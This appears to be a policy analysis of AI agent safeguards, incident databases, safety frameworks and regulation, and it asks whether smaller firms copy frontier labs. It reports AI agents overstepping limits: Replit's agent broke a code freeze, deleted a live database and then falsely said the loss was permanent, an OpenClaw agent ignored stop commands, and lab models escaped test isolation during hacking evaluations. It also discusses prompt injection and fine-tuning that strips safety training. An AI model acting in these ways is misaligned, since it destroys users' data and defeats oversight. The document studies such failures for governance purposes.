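GLM-5.3 comes close to the situation described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses because it combines strong hacking ability with weak safeguards, but neither company is known to have used its clause in response. When Z.ai released the weights, both still required organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, and Anthropic responded by publishing its criticism. The weakened pledges to pause show that competitors' conduct now influences what the labs promise, but not yet that a lab has removed a working safeguard because a less careful developer did without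 one. If a lab did so, the effect would reach well beyond its own products, because most agents that other companies build run on the labs' models, and those using that lab's models would automatically lose the same protection.

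## What incident records can and cannot show

If missing safeguards make agents more dangerous, organisations that lack them should suffer more harm for the same amount of agent use. Researchers have collected well over a thousand reports of failures by AI agents and chatbots, but these are not enough to check this, mainly because nobody has counted the much larger number of times that nothing went wrong.

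### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogue 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, news reports and court records, and merged duplicate reports of the same event. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

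The registry separates realised harm, which someone actually suffered, from weaknesses that have only been demonstrated. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. There is no record of a customer losing anything, so the registry doesn't count this as realised harm.

In 336 of the 487 records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. Most of the rest come from people who tested a product and reported a weakness without hurting anyone, so 24% is not the share of agents, or of their mistakes, that cause harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving it out raises the share to 31%.

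The registry also contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused actual harm. These are the most relevant to the copying claim, which is about carelessness more than crime. However, 44 of the 92 involve physical machines that don't use generative AI. Among the 336 records, 38 involved no attacker, and 34 of those involved actual harm.

### Why more autonomous agents look more harmful

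Realised harm appears in 8% of the records where the agent needed approval for a consequential action and in 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. The table, calculated from the registry's counts, shows why this doesn't mean that removing approvals makes agents almost seven times as dangerous. A field event is either a real attack (or attempted attack) or a failure without an attacker. All other records are demonstrations or reports of weaknesses.

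| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Field events | Realised harm, all records | Realised harm, field events only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Approval-gated | 25 | 2 | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 | 40 (24%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 | 32 (54%) | 30 of 33 |

At every level of autonomy, field events usually involved harm and other records almost never did, so the overall share of records involving harm depends on how many are field events. Field events make up 8% of the approval-gated records and 56% of the fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry to give each group the same mix of record types, the shares involving harm were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents. These adjusted figures are still uncertain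 because there are so few approval-gated field events.

Approval may be the reason that so few approval-gated agents appear among the field events. It may also be that few people run agents that way, or that harm is less likely to reach the news when a person approved the action. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how much people use each kind of agent. The table has 30 harmful field events for fully autonomous agents and two for approval-gated ones. The registry is consistent with autonomous agents being 15 times as dangerous, if both kinds did the same amount of work, or equally dangerous, if the autonomous ones did 15 times as much.

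Its labels may also distort the comparison because they describe how independently the agent acted in the event, not how its owner had configured it. If an agent was supposed to ask for approval but went ahead without it, the event would count against more autonomous agents, although the failure was in an approval step.

The registry has even less information about safeguards. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish how any safeguard performed. The registry also doesn't record how well equipped the operator was, so researchers can't use it to distinguish frontier labs from less-equipped organisations.

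### Three other collections

Other researchers used different sources and found different problems. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, searched the web for reports of agents causing harm or serving an attacker. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, took their cases from two existing databases of AI incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied coding agents through the complaints and bug reports that users post on GitHub.

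| Collection | Source | Size | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent security events | Reports from January 2025 to October 2026, checked against more detailed sources | 199 | Hostile instructions in something the agent reads (82) |
| Human-agent interaction failures | Two public databases of AI incidents | 695 | The agent does more than the user asked, or reaches further (261) |
| Coding-agent failures | 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 models and tools | 547 | The agent breaks an explicit instruction (221) |

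Hostile instructions top the first list because researchers often demonstrate them. Of the 199 events, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on a product, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Of the 72 events that harmed someone outside a test, only two used prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live system instead of a test copy (23 events), and having the authority to do something serious without a further check (21 events).

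In the Agent Incident Registry, by contrast, 44 of the 81 harmful records are real attacks. The difference comes partly from the rules for inclusion. Wang, Alam and colleagues, for example, leave out agents whose owners were malicious and put attack campaigns in a separate group. The balance between accidents and attacks is therefore not yet well established.

Press reports also contain mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 reports they first collected, and the sources contradicted two more. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

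The 695 interaction failures cover a decade and include failures of chatbots and voice assistants, as well as a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted them into 12 kinds and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. They infer that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures but doesn't prevent them. Their counts can't support that conclusion, because a kind of failure could occur at both levels and still be much rarer at one.

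Wang, Zhu and colleagues found one pattern that suggests how autonomy could matter. In 60 cases the user could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and the AI was highly autonomous in 54 of them. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. But the two databases don't record how autonomous an agent was, whether it had an approval step, or how many actions it had taken since a person last intervened, so the researchers could only roughly estimate autonomy from the reports. They also missed some cases. Of 280 records they had set aside that were later checked, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 are missing in total.

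Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 coding-agent failures (60%) as high or critical in severity. People are more likely to post about a lost database than a small annoyance, so the true share of serious failures is probably lower. The tools include Anthropic's Claude Code, so the collection reflects both a lab's own product and how people used it. The latest monthly figures are for January 2026, before Anthropic previewed auto mode, so they don't measure how well that mode's classifier works.

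### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested what caused the harm. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, nearly always with a control version that left out only the hazard blamed in the report. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

The researchers put a hazard in the agent's path every time, so the 18% to 33% figures don't measure how often accidents happen in ordinary work. But the two versions were otherwise the same in nearly all cases, so the difference in results is good evidence about causes, which a list of incidents can't provide.

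About half of the rebuilt incidents were also tested with at least one safeguard. No model caused harm when a user had to confirm its actions. That user was simulated and approved only what the task required, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. The result therefore shows how much an attentive reviewer could prevent, but not how much protection a firm loses by removing prompts that nobody reads.

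### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for companies that sell software by subscription, was building an application for it on the vibe-coding platform Replit. After nine days, according to SaaStr's account, Replit's agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran some database queries that returned no results, then issued destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands. It also told him, wrongly, that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described how to restore an earlier version, including the database.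 Lemkin tried the restore anyway and recovered the data, according to a blog post by Vanlightly.

The most important missing safeguard was a separate database for development. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The code freeze was only a written request that the platform couldn't enforce, and the agent didn't need approval for each command.

The experiments support SaaStr's emphasis on the shared database. In the version rebuilt by Wang, Alam and colleagues, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions when development and live use shared a database, and in none of the 15 sessions when they had separate ones. However, the rebuilt agent wiped the records by running a test suite that reset the database, which differs somewhat from SaaStr's account of the original event.

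Claude Code, a frontier lab's product, had one of the missing safeguards. At the time, it asked for approval before each command by default, so Lemkin would have had a chance to refuse the deletion, unless he had turned the prompts off or was approving them by habit. But Claude Code can't ensure that a customer keeps test data and live data apart. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention a case in which it ran a command that destroyed the production systems of the site DataTalks.Club. A few days after the Replit deletion, according to Vanlightly, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

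SaaStr's account doesn't mention any lab's practice as a model for the shared database or the agent's freedom. A single database is simpler for beginners, which is enough reason for a platform to choose one. The case therefore shows a missing safeguard but not copying. Premise 4 is more plausible here. If Lemkin would otherwise have hired a developer, the developer would probably have kept the databases separate.

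Replit responded quickly. In a post quoted by NDTV, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised separate databases, an investigation and a refund. Replit's documentation now describes separate development and production databases. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that they still didn't enforce a code freeze.

### The deleted email at Meta

In 2026 an alignment director at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend, let an OpenClaw agent work on her Gmail inbox and told it only to suggest deletions. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent then shortened its record of the conversation to fit the model's limited memory, lost her instruction in the process, and began deleting emails.

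She saw what was happening and repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it continued. Wang, Zhu and colleagues quote her as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to end the program from her computer, and by then more than 200 emails were permanently lost. Both research teams give short second-hand accounts, which don't establish how she had configured the agent.

The deployment seems to have lacked a limit on deletion that didn't depend on the agent's memory, and a stop command that worked from wherever the user was. An enforced rule that blocked deletion or required approval for it would still have applied after the agent lost the user's instruction, but OpenClaw doesn't require approval by default.

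A lab's agent might have avoided the deletions. Claude Code offers enforced rules of this kind, and its classifier could also have blocked the deletions if it still received her original instruction after the agent had shortened the conversation. But labs' agents can also cause such losses. When a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, it deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs, according to the incident report that Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite.

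There is no sign that she was copying a lab's practice. OpenClaw's tendency to act without approval has origins outside the labs. Although she worked at a large AI company, she didn't have its safeguards when using the agent on her own, so she was a less-equipped actor. Her expertise didn't help much either, because she had no quick way to apply it once the agent was running.

If she would otherwise have sorted the inbox herself, the agent created a new risk. An agent that only suggested deletions would have been safer, and she thought she had one.

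### When the labs' own safeguards failed

In 2026, models from several frontier labs entered the systems of real organisations while the labs or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August.

The causes differed. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to be isolated. Anthropic's models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a contractor's configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Google's Gemini also had unintended internet access. Google says the model stopped in all three of its cases, though only after it had got in. The public evidence is least certain for Gemini because it consists of press reports and company statements.

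Monitoring didn't always lead anyone to act. OpenAI's systems detected suspicious activity almost two weeks before its agents broke into an outside company, yet the tests continued. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported three incidents, then found a fourth among sessions that the review had left out. A small firm that keeps no records will miss more incidents, since even a lab with a security team can miss one in its own records.

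Critics also argue that labs often use models internally without the safeguards that customers get. The test incidents give this argument some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the models' usual protections against hacking to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's staff also used one model widely before outside testing had finished. But these cases don't show that safeguards are usually absent inside the labs, where much of the staff's everyday programming runs under Claude Code's classifier or OpenAI's Auto-review.

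Premise 1 therefore needs narrowing. It still holds for unattended programming agents, which the labs pair with automated checks. In the hacking tests, the matching safeguard was isolation, which failed or was never properly in place, so a company that copied those tests exactly would have copied the same flaw.

Few less-equipped organisations run hacking tests on advanced models, so these incidents reveal little about how a dental clinic should configure an agent. They do show that having more staff and safeguards does not make the labs a reliable example of safe practice. They also make it harder to compare labs with other organisations, because labs look for incidents and sometimes publish them. Of the 199 events that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, 30 took place in AI developers' own test environments.

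### The data that would settle the question

Aviation has the same difficulty with voluntary reports. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns that reports to its aviation safety system can't be used to estimate how often something happens. The studies of keyhole gallbladder surgery could compare new adopters with experienced ones because they recorded every operation, including those that went well, and a similar comparison for agents would need an equivalent count.

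The number of incidents that become public depends on three things:

public incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of incidents that become public

Counts of public incidents can't show whether less-equipped firms have a higher incident rate than the labs unless we also know how much each group uses agents and what share of its incidents becomes public. In an invented example, the firms have 60 public incidents in a year and the labs have 20, so the firms seem three times as dangerous. If the firms also used agents three times as much, the rates would be equal. But if half of the labs' incidents and only a tenth of the firms' became public, the true totals would be 40 for the labs and 600 for the firms, and the firms' rate would be five times the labs' after allowing for use.

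A useful dataset would record the following for each group of operators:

- how often their agents took consequential actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or releasing software, because one overnight session may contain more of these than fifty short ones
- whether the operator had its own evaluation and monitoring staff
- which safeguards were on at the time, including prompts, automated checks, isolation, enforced rules and working backups
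- every incident above a fixed level of harm, found by the same method for all operators.

The best comparison for premise 4 would be between less-equipped operators who dropped approvals without adding a check and similar operators who kept approvals, added the check or used no agent. Comparing a startup with Anthropic would mix the effect of the safeguard with differences in skill and kind of work. Even perfectly accurate accident rates wouldn't establish premise 2, because they don't show where an operator got the idea to drop approvals.

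Serious incidents are probably rare, so comparing the safety of different arrangements would require a large dataset. If one arrangement caused harm in 1 in 100,000 sessions and another in 2 in 100,000, researchers would need about 2.3 million sessions of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Only large suppliers have that many. Anthropic counted three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or about one in 47,000. This count is unusual because the total number of sessions is known, but it comes from hacking tests, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary work.

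Anthropic could already make one such comparison. Enterprise and pay-as-you-go customers got auto mode as the default about six weeks after other Claude Code customers. Researchers could measure how harm per consequential action changed in each group over those six weeks, and look separately at small firms. This would avoid the main weaknesses of Anthropic's published comparison of flagged sessions.

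It would still leave out bypass mode (the setting that matters most for premise 3) and agents such as OpenClaw that run on people's own computers. A company that supplies the model for such an agent can count the requests it receives, but it usually can't tell whether the agent was isolated, whether anyone was watching, or whether any deleted files had a backup. Researchers would have to get that information from the operators, including the many who had no incident to report.

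## How safeguards reach less-equipped actors

Premise 3 holds only if a firm that adopts a lab's practice lacks the matching safeguard. The main objection is that safeguards spread too, often without any effort by the firm. They can come from the model's training, the hosting company's checks, the default settings and isolation in the agent's software, or duties set by law, standards or contracts. The table shows what happens to each when a firm changes its set-up. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples.

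| Route | Firm downloads the model and runs it | Firm fine-tunes the model | Firm uses another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Remains, but anyone with the weights can remove it | May weaken or disappear | Remains, perhaps untested with the new tools |
| Host's checks | Lost | Remain if the same company still hosts the model | Remain for requests that pass through the host |
| Defaults and isolation | Depend on the firm's own harness | Unaffected | Replaced by the new harness's |
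| Legal duties | Depend on how the firm uses the model | May pass to the firm if the change is large | May pass to the firm if the purpose changes |

### Training inside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when working alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, describes several methods that developers usually combine. They can train the model to imitate examples of good responses, including refusals. They can also have people compare different answers to the same question, then reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. A second AI system can also compare answers using a list of written principles, which allows many more comparisons.

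Everyone who uses the model gets this protection without configuring anything. It accounts for most of the latest Claude models' resistance to prompt injection in bypass mode. The developer pays for the training, but the training can also make a model refuse users' legitimate work.

Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards trained into a model, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. This doesn't show that ordinary customisation is dangerous, since a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices isn't using harmful examples. But the firm would have to test the new model to know whether the safeguards still work, and a less-equipped firm may have nobody who can. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for fine-tuning to expose. However, the same biology that helps someone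 make a pathogen more dangerous also helps vaccine researchers, so leaving it out makes the model less useful to them, and a user can still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

A model also can't learn from training which of a firm's databases is live. SaaStr needed a separate development database more than a model that was better at refusing harmful requests. Training is therefore well suited to guarding against hijacking, but is only a partial safeguard for unattended work.

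### Checks by the hosting company

When people use a model over the internet, the company that hosts it can check what they send and what the model returns. It can use simple filters, separate models that classify the text, or probes, which check the model's internal activity for warning signs. It can then block a response, or limit some abilities to customers whose identity it has verified. For customers, these checks mean higher prices, delays and some wrongly blocked requests.

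An OpenClaw user also gets the host's checks if the model runs on the host's servers. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not get them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such a firm could use its own classifiers and user monitoring, but somebody would have to set them up and respond to the warnings.

These checks also mostly address other dangers. The Forum's account concentrates on help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves or do AI research on their own. A dental clinic's agent that deleted next week's appointments would probably trigger none of the checks for these dangers, because deleting appointments is routine. A host's misuse checks therefore can't replace the auto mode classifier when a firm removes permission prompts.

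### Default settings and isolation

When organisations start using unattended agents, default settings come closest to ensuring that they also get the matching safeguard. Most Claude Code users now get the auto mode classifier by default.

Isolation takes more work because someone has to decide which files and services the agent needs. Isolation has to restrict access to files and the network. An agent that can read every file and reach the internet could send out the firm's passwords. If an agent has no network access but can change system files, hostile instructions could lead it to alter the settings that keep it offline.

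The idea of isolating agents has spread beyond the American labs. DeepSeek has built a platform that runs many sandboxes at once, and Huawei's cloud business publishes advice on isolating OpenClaw. Users who follow that advice have a safeguard equivalent to the labs', even if they have never used a lab's product, though advice reaches fewer people than a default setting does.

Default safeguards are part of the harness, so a firm can lose them by running the same model in a different harness. The clearest example is OpenClaw, which switches off Codex's approvals and sandbox. A new harness may have its own protections, such as OpenClaw's optional reviewer. For premise 3, a firm's choice of harness may therefore matter more than which organisation's working habits it admires.

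### How written safety frameworks spread

Developers also make written promises, some of which have become legal duties. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. Four more companies joined later.

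In the latest full count, from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists eight signatories without a framework, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026.

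METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
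| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. The framework from Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, contains four. It leaves out the thresholds and the full tests of a model's abilities, which take considerable expertise. But resources don't explain all the differences, since NVIDIA's framework contains only five.

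The wording of such promises has spread further than the frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that a set of commitments by Chinese companies resembles the Seoul text in its promises to test for severe threats and be open about what models can do. The shared wording is good evidence that the Seoul text influenced the safeguards these companies promised. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by late 2025.

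### Published frameworks and actual practice

A company that publishes a framework without doing the work it describes is also decoupling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion could score 54%. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying safeguards that they lack and others already have.

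Many of the promises are too vague to check. Companies write, for example, that they "may consider" a pause. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' agreement.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, but a company may do more or less than it promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standard audits and little public information. A late 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated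 content and worst on protecting model weights. Decoupling would produce this pattern, because outsiders can look for a watermark but can't inspect a company's security. However, companies also have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so they may have protected their weights better than the study suggests.

A costly decision is better evidence that a company takes its safeguards seriously. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when it could have sold the model widely, although its framework may not have been the reason. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and it had published no framework when the Future of Life Institute last checked.

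Newer pledges mostly come from the same large companies. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI made commitments to the White House in September 2026 that include independent audits. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten principles in Britain that December. Between those two agreements, Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document is too weak to be effective. Mistral's record supports the criticism, since it still had no framework two years after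 its promise in Seoul.

None of these pledges covers a firm that only uses agents. METR has drafted an example framework for developers below the frontier, but it would be of little use to a firm that doesn't develop models, such as a dental clinic.

### Legal duties and standards

California's law SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law reduces the scope for decoupling, but only at the companies that already have the most safeguards.

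The European Union's AI Act covers many more organisations. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output and stop them. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border control.

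*Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it creates a risk. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timetable updated in October 2026. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. By October only one standard, on quality management, was ready.

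Compliance will also be expensive for a small firm. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for some high-risk systems. A lab can spread that cost over millions of customers, but a startup might pay it for a system with ten users.

Under *Article 25* of the AI Act (European Commission), a firm also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A recruitment agency that set up OpenClaw to rank job applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties. The rules for modified models are less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't always make a firm the provider of a new one, and that neither the Act nor its guidelines establish who is responsible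 when it doesn't. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), officials were still writing guidelines on substantial modification and the division of responsibilities in June.

Many of the agents relevant to the copying claim fall outside these rules. A startup's programming agent and a clinic's booking assistant are not usually high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and most free and open-source systems unless their use is high-risk or otherwise regulated.

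The United States has no comparable federal law, and Duball describes the White House commitments as self-regulation. CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, have begun work on security standards for agents and asked companies for evidence. Such standards are normally voluntary, but a contract can make them binding. A hospital could refuse to buy software from a supplier that runs its agents without isolation. An insurer could charge that supplier more, though insurers don't yet have good methods for pricing agent failures.

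An international group of researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 and published a consensus in July that goes further in dividing up the duties for agents. It says an agent's developer should limit the agent's tools to what the current task needs and build checks that run before a tool is used. The deployer should adjust those limits to its own circumstances, decide which actions need fresh approval, and prevent the agent from having excessive access to the computer it runs on. Cloud companies should supply isolated environments, but the main duty to enforce isolation falls on whoever controls the product. On that principle, OpenAI is responsible for isolating the agents it hosts, while a firm that installs OpenClaw on its own server is responsible for much of the isolation itself.

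The consensus isn't binding, and it leaves deployers with work that less-equipped ones may not know how to do. Some dangers can't be controlled by any deployer alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that an organisation can govern a claims-processing system alone if it controls every agent in it. If its agents deal with other companies' agents in a marketplace, it needs shared rules. On the open internet, it depends on infrastructure it doesn't control.

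### Approving each action or being able to intervene

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that rules should ensure that people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action. Its best argument is that people can't pay attention for long enough. A person would need almost 14 hours to approve the 10,000 Codex actions in OpenAI's snapshot at five seconds each, and would probably stop reading early on. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught few dangerous commands even in much shorter sessions. The EU's general rule on human oversight is close to Anthropic's position.

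Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives approval a larger role. It wants organisations to define when an agent must get a person's approval before acting, especially for sensitive actions. The strongest argument for this is that some actions, such as deleting a database, can finish before anyone can intervene. In tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, no model caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm its actions.

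Anthropic's strongest reply is that real users pay less attention than the simulated one did. An automated check isn't affected by fatigue and can block a deletion at any hour. But Anthropic also tells people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the two sides partly agree. Neither wants a person to approve every file edit, and both want human review of some consequential actions. They still disagree about whether the rules should specify those actions or leave the choice to each organisation.

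For less-equipped organisations, a short list of actions that require human approval seems better than a general duty to be able to intervene. A firm with no night staff can meet the general duty with a stop button that nobody is there to press, whereas a duty to approve deletions of customer data requires somebody to at least answer the prompt. If prompts are rare, that person is more likely to read them. Telling people to be careful is a weaker remedy. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

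### Who is responsible for imitation

Few people argue that labs should be legally liable whenever another firm imitates them. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers comes closest to holding a lab responsible for its example, by blaming Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge for weakening safety frameworks generally. The strongest argument for such responsibility is that a lab knows which safeguards make its practice acceptably safe and can describe them with little effort, while a firm that hears only about the practice may not know there are safeguards to copy.

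The EU assigns duties according to what each organisation does with a system, and Mills stresses that deployers can't pass their compliance risk to suppliers. There are good reasons to put the main duty on operators. Only the operator knows which databases the agent can reach, whether there are backups and whether anyone is watching. Holding labs liable for imitation would also require proof that the lab's example caused the operator's choice, and there is hardly any such evidence for any of the practices considered here. Labs might respond by publishing less about how they work, including their safeguards, which would leave imitators with even less information.

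The best reply is that making a clinic responsible doesn't make it competent. If its staff have never heard of a command classifier, the threat of a fine won't lead them to install one. Labs are also suppliers, so they can protect many operators directly through their defaults, whether or not those operators are imitating anyone. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments took the middle position that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true, but it leaves open who should do what.

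A workable division would make labs responsible for the defaults in their own products and for describing the matching safeguard whenever they promote a practice. Labs would have both duties even if no one could prove that others had copied them. Operators would be responsible for what they connect to an agent and for any protection they turn off. The hardest cases involve other developers' software that runs a lab's product on the operator's behalf. When OpenClaw runs Codex without its approvals or sandbox, OpenAI didn't choose that arrangement and the user may not know about it. OpenClaw's maintainers chose it, but the AI Act mostly exempts free software like theirs.
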